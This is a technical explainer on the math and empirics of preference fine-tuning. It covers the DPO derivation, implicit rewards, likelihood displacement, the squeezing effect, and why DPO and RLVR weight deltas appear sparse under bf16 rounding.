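$$\Delta h_l = \Delta W_l\,h_{l-1} + W_l\,\Delta h_{l-1} + \Delta W_l\,\Delta h_{l-1}.$$

A layer's weight delta acts on the layer's old input, the old weights pass on the change from earlier layers, and the delta acts on that change too. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) finds that a product over the relative changes in the layers controls the relative change in the function, which can therefore grow almost exponentially with depth. For example, in a chain of 32 layers that each multiply a number by 1, raising every factor to 1.01 increases the output by 37%. Alternating factors of 1.01 and 0.99 give a delta of the same length but lower the output by less than 0.2%.

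Each layer in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so much of the combined effect of changes across layers is a sum. If the change in each of 32 layers raises a token's logit by 0.05, the total increase is 1.6, which multiplies the token's odds by about five. If the signs were random, the total would typically be about 0.28, up or down.

Gradient training favours the aligned case. To first order, the loss on the training example changes by minus $\eta$ times the sum of the squared lengths of the matrices' gradients. A squared length is never negative, so each matrix's update, however small its share, lowers the loss on that example.

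## What a preference objective asks the function to become

The update formulas above describe one training step. To see where thousands of steps lead, we need to know which function would minimise the loss. For preference-based fine-tuning, we can find that function exactly if we ignore the weights and let the model assign any probabilities to its responses.

### The best function for a given reward

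For each prompt $x$, RLHF maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the maximum in a few lines. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio over the same responses as the reward, so both terms fit under one average:

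$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z(x)$ turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

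Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best function is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the probabilities then rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum, $\beta=1$ | Optimum, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
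| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL from the reference | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

For $\beta=1$, the unscaled values are 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to 2.15. Response C has the highest reward but doesn't become the most likely, because the reference model rarely produced it. Halving $\beta$ squares every multiplier, so the odds of C against A grow by a factor of 55 instead of 7.4.

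The optimum only multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, but very unlikely responses tend to stay unlikely. If a response starts at $10^{-12}$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies its odds relative to an average response by about 22,000, which still leaves its probability near $10^{-8}$. In this idealised setting, preference tuning reweights what the reference model could already produce. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well, but a network with shared weights need not reach the ideal optimum.

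### From the optimum to the DPO loss

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly. RLHF approaches it by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the weights. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The model assumes that a rater picks $y_w$ with probability

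$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A reward advantage of 1 means the rater picks that response 73% of the time, and an advantage of 2 means 88%. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels in the difference. The intractable sum is gone. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and taking minus the log-probability of the rater's choice gives the DPO loss for one pair:

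$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\,\big[\text{log-ratio}(y_w) - \text{log-ratio}(y_l)\big].$$

Both log-ratios compare the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with the reference model. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model doesn't depend on $\theta$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

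Each descent step moves the weights along the gradient that raises the preferred response's probability and against the gradient that raises the rejected response's. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ weights each pair. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the trained model and the reference are identical. It falls to 0.12 for a pair with $u=2$ and rises to 0.88 for one with $u=-2$, so pairs in the wrong order get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

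In this loss, which has no KL penalty term, the coefficient $\beta$ sets how large a gap in log-ratios corresponds to a given preference. If raters chose $y_w$ nine times out of ten, the loss would be lowest at $u=2.2$, which for $\beta=0.1$ is a log-ratio gap of 22. But a typical dataset has only one judgement per pair, and the loss for such a pair keeps falling as $u$ grows, for any $\beta$. In practice, then, how close the model stays to its starting point depends heavily on the learning rate and the length of training.

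### What "secretly a reward model" means for the delta

The DPO paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The reward in question is the implicit reward,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written this way for some model, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimum.

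The subtitle describes a relation between two models, although it sounds like a discovery about the inside of the network. Computing the implicit reward requires both the tuned model and the reference model, and the tuned weights need not contain any part that scores responses. The relation also holds without preference data. The log-ratio between an SFT checkpoint and its base model, multiplied by any $\beta$, is a reward for which the SFT checkpoint is the exact KL-regularised optimum.

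For the weight delta, the claim becomes concrete through the first-order expansion. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, use it to write

$$\hat r(x,y) \approx \beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

In this linear approximation, the weight delta $\Delta\theta$ holds the coefficients of a linear scoring rule. A response's features are the derivatives of its log-probability at the starting weights, and its score is the dot product of those features with $\Delta\theta$. The DPO loss depends on $\Delta\theta$ only through the scores of the responses in the dataset, so very different deltas, sparse or dense, can reach the same loss.

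It takes experiments to tell whether the implicit reward is a good reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. An explicit reward model computes its score from the final hidden state with one extra linear layer. In a controlled test, the prompts were questions about whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, explicit models scored 100% and implicit ones about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the implicit models' ranking on the paraphrases.

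Their analysis of a single gradient step explains how this can happen. With the hidden states held fixed, the change in an explicit reward depends on how much the hidden states of two responses overlap. For an implicit reward, each overlap is also multiplied by a coefficient that depends on whether the tokens match. This coefficient is often negative for different tokens in similar contexts, because raising one token's probability lowers the probability of its competitors, including synonyms. On general chat data, implicit reward models again did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated responses, but they matched or beat them when the test moved to mathematics or code.

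The implicit reward can also be accurate about answers the model can't produce. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to prefer correct Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, yet the model never generated a correct one. The reward is a log-ratio, which measures relative change, so a correct answer can outrank the wrong one even if its probability has only risen from extremely low to slightly higher.

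### Where real training departs from the ideal

For a given reward and $\beta$, RLHF and DPO have the same ideal optimum. If real runs reached it, the two methods would trace the same curve of reward against KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 large on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the known reward and PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward, so at least PPO did not reach the optimum.

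A network also can't set each response's probability separately, because the same weights serve all of them. Gopalan and colleagues work out what RLHF should do under this limit when $\beta$ is large and the model stays close to the reference. The average reward then changes roughly linearly with the delta, and the KL divergence roughly quadratically:

$$J \approx \text{constant} + a\cdot\Delta\theta - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta, \qquad \Delta\theta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{\dagger}a.$$

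Here $a$ is the gradient of the average reward at the starting weights. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly moving in each direction in weight space changes the output distribution, and $F^\dagger$ is its pseudo-inverse. The ideal delta follows the reward gradient, but moves less along directions that change the output distribution a lot. Doubling $\beta$ halves the delta's length.

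DPO can miss this target even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In an example from the same paper, a model has one weight $\theta$ and three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so they are equally likely at $\theta=0$. With $\beta=10$, the formula gives $\theta=-0.05$, which favours the second response, the best one, and raises the average reward from 1 to 1.017. But if almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO sets $\theta=0.1$ to match the reward gap of 1 between them. That raises the first response's probability to 0.367, but lowers the best one's to 0.301 and the average reward to 0.968. If the raters had mostly compared the first two responses, DPO would have found $\theta=-0.05$.

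A model with one weight is a great simplification, and the comparison assumes that RLHF's reward model is accurate. But the problem is general, because a network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses. DPO can therefore only find the closest reward the weights can express, and what counts as closest depends on which pairs are in the dataset. To address this, Gopalan and colleagues proposed AuxDPO, which gives each training response an adjustable offset to absorb the part of the reward that the weights can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and tested it on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gain suggests that the limits on what the weights can express matter in real networks, although an exam score measures this only indirectly.

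### What the loss leaves open

The data are also finite, and a preference dataset usually has only two of the astronomically many possible responses to each prompt. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of these two responses. Suppose the preferred response starts with probability 0.30 and the rejected one with probability 0.10, and $\beta=1$.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All others | Loss |
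|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.693 |
| Outcome 1 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.182 |
| Outcome 2 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.182 |

In both outcomes, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of 5, so the loss is the same. But in the second outcome, the preferred response's probability has halved, and the other responses, which no rater has judged, have gained a total of 0.24 in probability.

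*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces this gap to the derivation. It changes the RLHF objective so that the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Solving this weaker problem and repeating the substitution yields the same DPO loss. The penalty for one response is proportional to $t\log t$, where $t$ is its new probability divided by the reference's. That expression is lowest at $t=1/e$, so without the balancing terms for the other responses, the penalty favours making those in the dataset less likely. At the optimum, each of them has at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Minimising the DPO loss is therefore compatible with a function nobody intended, but this result doesn't predict what a given run will do, because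 that depends on the network and the training steps.

### The squeezing effect

Experiments show that the preferred response often does become less likely. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace how this happens by applying the one-step formula to preference pairs. In the notation used above, a DPO step changes the log-probabilities at another text $x'$ by

$$\Delta\log p(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\,A(x')\,\big[K(x',x_w)\,g_w - K(x',x_l)\,g_l\big],$$

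with one such term for each token of the two responses. Here $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the prompt followed by the preferred or rejected response up to that token. Each error signal is the one SFT on that response would give, multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$. SFT has only the first term, which pulls up the training response and, through the kernel $K$, responses like it. DPO adds a push down on the rejected response and its relatives.

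Lowering a token's probability by gradient ascent on its loss also raises every other logit, in proportion to the current probability of its token. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, pushing down the last one with a step of size 1 directly on the logits changes them by 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and −0.99.

| Token | Before | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.80 | 0.890 |
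| Second | 0.15 | 0.087 |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.021 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability could fall by at most 0.01, but the most likely token's probability rose by 0.09, nearly all of it from tokens that weren't rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove for logistic regression that pushing down an output in this way always raises the probability of the most likely other output. The effect is strongest when the distribution is peaked and the rejected token is already unlikely, because almost no probability can then come from the rejected token.

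At the first token where two responses differ, the squeeze cancels if only the logits move. Both terms then act on the same distribution, so the parts that depend on its probabilities cancel, leaving a push of +1 on the preferred token and −1 on the rejected one. After that token, the two responses have different prefixes, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

To test the account, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights and Qwen1.5 models of up to 1.8 billion on 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues or UltraFeedback. During training, they measured the log-probabilities of many other responses to 500 of the prompts. The log-probabilities of the preferred responses rose steadily during SFT, while those of paraphrases and even the rejected responses rose at first, then fell. The log-probabilities of preferred answers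 to *other* training questions kept rising, which could help explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with material from another.

During DPO, the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses grew as intended, but both became less likely, as did every other type of response tested. The preferred response's log-probability fell more slowly than that of its paraphrases. The lost probability appears to have moved to the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO, faster than that of the preferred response had risen during SFT. These tokens need not form a coherent reply, because each is chosen after a prefix of the preferred response. Still, their rise matches the predicted squeezing effect, and this concentration of probability on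 the most likely tokens is a plausible reason for the repetitive text that DPO models sometimes write.

The fall in the preferred response's probability matters less than which responses gain probability. Even after SFT, the average log-probability of a preferred response in these experiments was about −90, which corresponds to a probability near $10^{-39}$. No user would ever have seen that exact text, so making it rarer has no direct effect on anyone.

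### When the two responses are alike

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the preferred response's probability during training. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good, such as another spelling of the same answer, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They produced both kinds with a single training prompt and one-token responses. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, mostly in favour of variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Both drops are the largest during training, averaged over ten runs.

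With one-token responses, the squeeze on the logits cancels, so something else must be at work. The authors' theory locates it in the hidden state. A DPO step moves the final hidden state $h$ along $u_w-u_l$, the difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows. Take the rows "No" $=(-1,1)$, "Never" $=(-2,1)$ and "Yes" $=(1,0)$, with $h=(1,4)$. The logits are 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(1,0)$, since "Never" is here just a stronger "No", and that direction points straight towards "Yes". Moving $h$ to $(2,4)$ gives "No" 0.47, "Never" 0.06 and "Yes" 0.47. At $\beta=1$ the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.313, exactly as training intended, while "Yes" has become as likely as "No". (A full step would also change the unembedding rows, which raises "No" and lowers "Never" directly.)

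For longer responses, the theory adds the overlap between the hidden states of the two responses. Write $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred and rejected response. The authors' centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the group's score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, it rose. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the fall. CHES partly reflects length, because pairs with a high score often have a longer rejected response.

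In their most consequential experiment, they tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. They took prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, sampled two responses to each from the model before training it, and marked refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. Training on these pairs nevertheless lowered the refusal rate on the same prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama.

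Later work supports the link with similarity. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a condition under which the likelihood of the preferred response falls when the pair is similar, and in the run it plots, that likelihood first rises slowly and then declines. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single step also raised the likelihood of lightly edited copies of the preferred response. This is compatible with the reversed ranking of paraphrases in the implicit-reward experiments, because the coefficient in the one-step analysis depends on token overlap. The edited copies changed only some tokens, while the paraphrases shared few tokens with the originals.

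### On-policy and fixed pairs

A pair is on-policy if the model being trained wrote both responses, and off-policy if they came from people or other models. Olmo 3's Think DPO pairs, which two Qwen models wrote, are off-policy. RLHF with PPO is on-policy throughout because it keeps sampling from the current model. If a bad response becomes more likely, it soon turns up in the samples, where the reward model and the KL penalty can penalize it. DPO has no such correction, since even the "on-policy" version that Rafailov and colleagues describe samples its pairs only once, from the reference model, and the pairs go out of date as the model changes.

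Ren and Sutherland's analysis supports using on-policy pairs. A rejected response from another source is probably unlikely under the current model, which is when squeezing is worst. They cite earlier findings that on-policy variants often perform better, but their own experiments track only off-policy DPO.

In the refusal experiment, by contrast, the pairs that made the models less safe were on-policy. When Razin and colleagues trained on the fixed responses that come with SORRY-Bench, written by a range of models and labelled by people, the preferred responses became more likely and refusal rates didn't collapse. The two results are compatible. Sampling from one model makes the rejected response more likely, which reduces squeezing, but it also makes the pair more alike when the model nearly always refuses, because both responses will be refusals. Neither experiment varies one of these properties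 while holding the other fixed, so we can't say in general which matters more. When a model already shows a behaviour most of the time, the refusal result is a good reason to check that the two responses in each pair differ in that behaviour.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to filter the data. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response also prevented the collapse but raised refusals less. The drawback of filtering is that it discards 95% of the dataset, and keeping more than about 15% brought the problem back.

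Before DPO, Ren and Sutherland run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected responses are no longer in an unlikely region when DPO starts to lower their probability. They use ChatGPT and Claude 3 to compare the resulting model's answers with those of the ordinary pipeline.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
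| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training makes the model slightly worse before DPO, as one would expect from teaching it its worse answers. After DPO, the model is better for having had the extra training, though the size of the improvement varies by judge.

Other remedies alter the loss or the optimiser. Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a penalty based on $\frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t=1$ and so no longer favours lowering the probability of the responses in the dataset. In their loss, SquaredPO, the effective $\beta$ for a response doubles when its probability halves. On a summarisation dataset with Llama 3 8B Instruct, they report less displacement than with DPO, and quality that is competitive but not clearly better. This makes sense if much of the displacement in ordinary tasks is benign.

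In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) keep the DPO loss but compute its gradient at slightly perturbed output-layer weights. In their theory, which treats the hidden states as fixed, as Ren and Sutherland's does, pushing down rejected responses makes errors grow fastest where the loss is most curved, and a suitable perturbation damps this growth. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, perturbed training raised the log-probability of preferred responses, slowed its fall for rejected ones and stopped its growth for the most confident ones. They also report that the perturbation improved DPO's benchmark results on Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT.

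None of these has settled the matter. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described likelihood displacement as a critical issue for direct methods, and proposed using similar pairs only to judge whether a small random change to the weights is an improvement. The problem is not limited to DPO. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the one-step analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method common in RLVR, which also lowers the probability of some of the model's responses. In that setting, the responses are on-policy and a checker supplies the reward, so the size of the effect has to be measured separately.

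## Measuring the weights: how many change, in what directions

Subtracting one released checkpoint from another gives the weight delta, and the simplest measurement is to count its zeros. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for about ten models. SFT changed nearly every weight, while preference tuning and reinforcement learning left most unchanged.

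| Method | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | several | 6–15% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 86.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |

KTO and SimPO are related to DPO. The two GRPO models were trained on reasoning problems. Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, except for layer normalisation, whose weights hardly changed.

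Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the changed weights was sufficient. They recorded which weights a DPO run had changed, then repeated the run from the same starting checkpoint with all the others frozen. The second model averaged 41.9% on five benchmarks, against 40.3% for the first. The same test with PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, gave a similar result on mathematics. Freezing the other weights therefore did not lower the scores. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the full and partial runs agreed on every weight to within 0.0001, but this is weak evidence without the same comparison for the starting checkpoint. Such runs move each weight by only about a millionth per step, so the starting checkpoint may be almost as close to the final weights.

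The split between SFT and the other methods had exceptions. SFT on correct answers that Qwen2.5-Math 7B had written itself left 91% of its weights unchanged. DPO on pairs for which the model had no prior SFT left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes mainly from training on responses that are already likely under the model. The KL penalty made little difference. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. Several of these models are public checkpoints whose training settings differ or are not fully known, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the learning rate.

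### What bf16 can record

Whether a weight counts as unchanged depends on the number format. bf16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values are further apart for larger numbers. The gap is about 0.00012 ($2^{-13}$) near 0.02 and about 0.0078 just above 1.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced this fixed tolerance with a relative one:

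$$|w'-w| \le 0.001\,\max(|w|,|w'|).$$

Two different bf16 numbers always differ by at least 0.39% of the larger one, so this test counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical before and after. The fixed tolerance misses changes in very small weights. For example, it treats 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although more than a hundred bf16 values lie between them. By the stricter test, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged and RLVR left 36% to 92%. The stricter test can't fully explain the lower RLVR figures, because the checkpoints also differ and the fixed tolerance can miss changes only in stored weights below about 0.002.

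A larger issue is that rounding can hide or erase small training steps. Adam moves most weights by roughly the learning rate at each step, and 0.000001 is a common learning rate in reinforcement learning. Training software often keeps a master copy of the weights in fp32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant decimal digits, and rounds it to bf16 for each forward pass. Suppose a weight starts at a bf16 value near 0.02. Its master copy must move about 0.00006, half the gap to the next bf16 value, before the rounded weight changes. At that learning rate, this takes about 60 steps in the same direction. If the software keeps no master copy and rounds to the nearest bf16 value after every step, the weight returns to its starting value each time.

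At a learning rate of 0.00002, typical of SFT, the first visible change takes about three steps. At the reinforcement-learning rate, a weight near 1 takes thousands of steps to change visibly. Layer-normalisation weights usually start pretraining at 1, so rounding would explain why they hardly changed.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the effect step by step in RLVR on mathematics, using five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. About 99% of the gradient's entries were nonzero at each step, yet about 99% of the weights kept the same bf16 value. Miahi and Belilovsky also prove that, without weight decay and under the usual default settings, an Adam step can't move a weight by more than ten times the learning rate. At their learning rate of 0.000003, even a step of that size is too small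 to change the bf16 value of most weights. They couldn't raise the rate much, because GRPO became unstable above about 0.000005.

Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, found similar figures in a system for reinforcement learning across distant data centres. Each step changed between 1% and 3% of the weights in models from several families, and about 1% under each of three algorithms. Neither set of measurements includes DPO.

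These figures are for a single step. If every step changed a new random 1% of the weights, fewer than 2% would remain untouched after 400 steps. But one of the RLVR models that Zhu and colleagues examined had trained for more than 3,000 steps, and 38% of its weights were still unchanged. Many of the visible changes must therefore fall repeatedly on the same weights or cancel out.

Raising the learning rate directly tests the rounding explanation. When Zhu and colleagues did this, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The clearest evidence for DPO comes from *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026). In a first round of fine-tuning runs that stored the weights in bf16, 77% to 98% of them never changed. The later runs, which included DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B, stored the weights in fp32, and at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

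Rounding affects how training proceeds as well as how many weights end up changed. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, compared fp32 master weights with direct updates to bf16 weights. The best learning rate was higher with direct bf16 updates, especially for DPO. According to their analysis, this is because halving the learning rate with direct updates halves the intended step and also roughly halves the share of weights that move at all, so the expected decrease in loss shrinks to about a quarter. In RLVR, the two formats reached similar peak rewards once each had a suitable learning rate.

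A sparse bf16 delta correctly describes the change in the stored model, because the forward pass uses the rounded weights. But it isn't evidence that the unchanged weights played no part in training, or that the training method itself selects a small subnetwork.

### Why the same weights tend to change

Rounding alone does not explain which weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice from the same checkpoint with different random seeds. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along the rows or columns of the attention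 matrices.

To explain this, Zhu and colleagues propose a "three-gate" theory of RLVR. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

Each piece multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The list of singular values is the matrix's spectrum.

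The first gate limits the size of each step. Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples changes the output distribution only a little at a time, even without an explicit KL penalty, because the usual algorithms clip large changes in token probabilities. If the KL divergence of a step is at most $K$, and the output distribution has curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction the step uses, then the step's length is at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$.

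The second gate is the structure of the pretrained weights. A short step can't disturb the strongest pieces of a matrix very much:

$$|\sigma_i(W+\Delta W)-\sigma_i(W)| \le \|\Delta W\|_2, \qquad \sin\theta_k \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}.$$

Here $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the spectral norm, and $\theta_k$ is the largest angle by which the space spanned by the $k$ strongest directions turns. The authors infer that RLVR moves the weights in directions of low curvature, away from the strongest directions. The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides the smaller changes.

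These bounds apply to any sufficiently small step, including an SFT step or a random one, so they don't show that RLVR is biased toward weak directions. The first bound also requires $\mu > 0$, and it doesn't limit the function-preserving weight changes described earlier.

Zhu and colleagues therefore rotated or reordered parts of the attention weights in two layers without changing the model's function, then trained the model with RLVR. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers but stayed high elsewhere. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates. But rounding should produce much the same result, because the intervention also changes which positions in a matrix hold small weights, and small weights are the easiest to change visibly in bf16. Zhu and colleagues themselves found that visible changes favoured small weights.

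They also trained only the half of the weights that contribute most to the strongest pieces, and RLVR progressed more slowly than in any of their other partial runs. A run that trained the other half plus the small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed the full run. These results are better evidence for the theory because they measure learning, not just which positions changed. But the weights that contribute most to the strongest pieces tend to be large, so rounding may also have slowed their training.

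For DPO, Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, propose an explanation that doesn't involve rounding. They apply the linear approximation of the implicit reward, given earlier, to the difference $m_i$ between the two responses of pair $i$:

$$m_i \approx \Phi_i\cdot\Delta\theta, \qquad \Phi_i = \beta\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

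Gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i A_i\,\Phi_i,$$

where $A_i$ adds up the DPO weighting $\sigma(-m_i)$ over training, which fades once the model orders a pair with confidence. If some delta can order every pair correctly, the direction of $\Delta\theta$ converges to the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest $m_i$ as large as possible for a delta of fixed length.

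For example, if three pairs have $\Phi_1=(1,0)$, $\Phi_2=(0,1)$ and $\Phi_3=(3,3)$, the maximum-margin direction is $(0.71, 0.71)$. It gives the first two pairs a margin of 0.71 and the third a margin of 4.2. Only the two hard pairs, called the support pairs, determine the final direction, so removing the third pair wouldn't change it.

Sparsity in the weights then requires each $\Phi_i$ to be sparse. Sasaki and Sato attribute this sparsity to cancellation. If two responses begin with the same words, the gradients for those words are identical and cancel. After the first word that differs, even shared words have different contexts, so their gradients cancel only in part. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion weights, more than 90% of the entries of a typical $\Phi_i$ were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% for the corresponding SFT gradient. The measured $\Phi_i$ includes the factor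 $\beta$ and the SFT gradient doesn't, so a fixed cutoff for "near zero" would exaggerate the contrast when $\beta$ is small.

There was also some evidence for support pairs. After three epochs of DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the top 100 of 1,000 pairs accounted for 52% of the sum of the $A_i$, but the remaining 48% was spread over the other 900 pairs.

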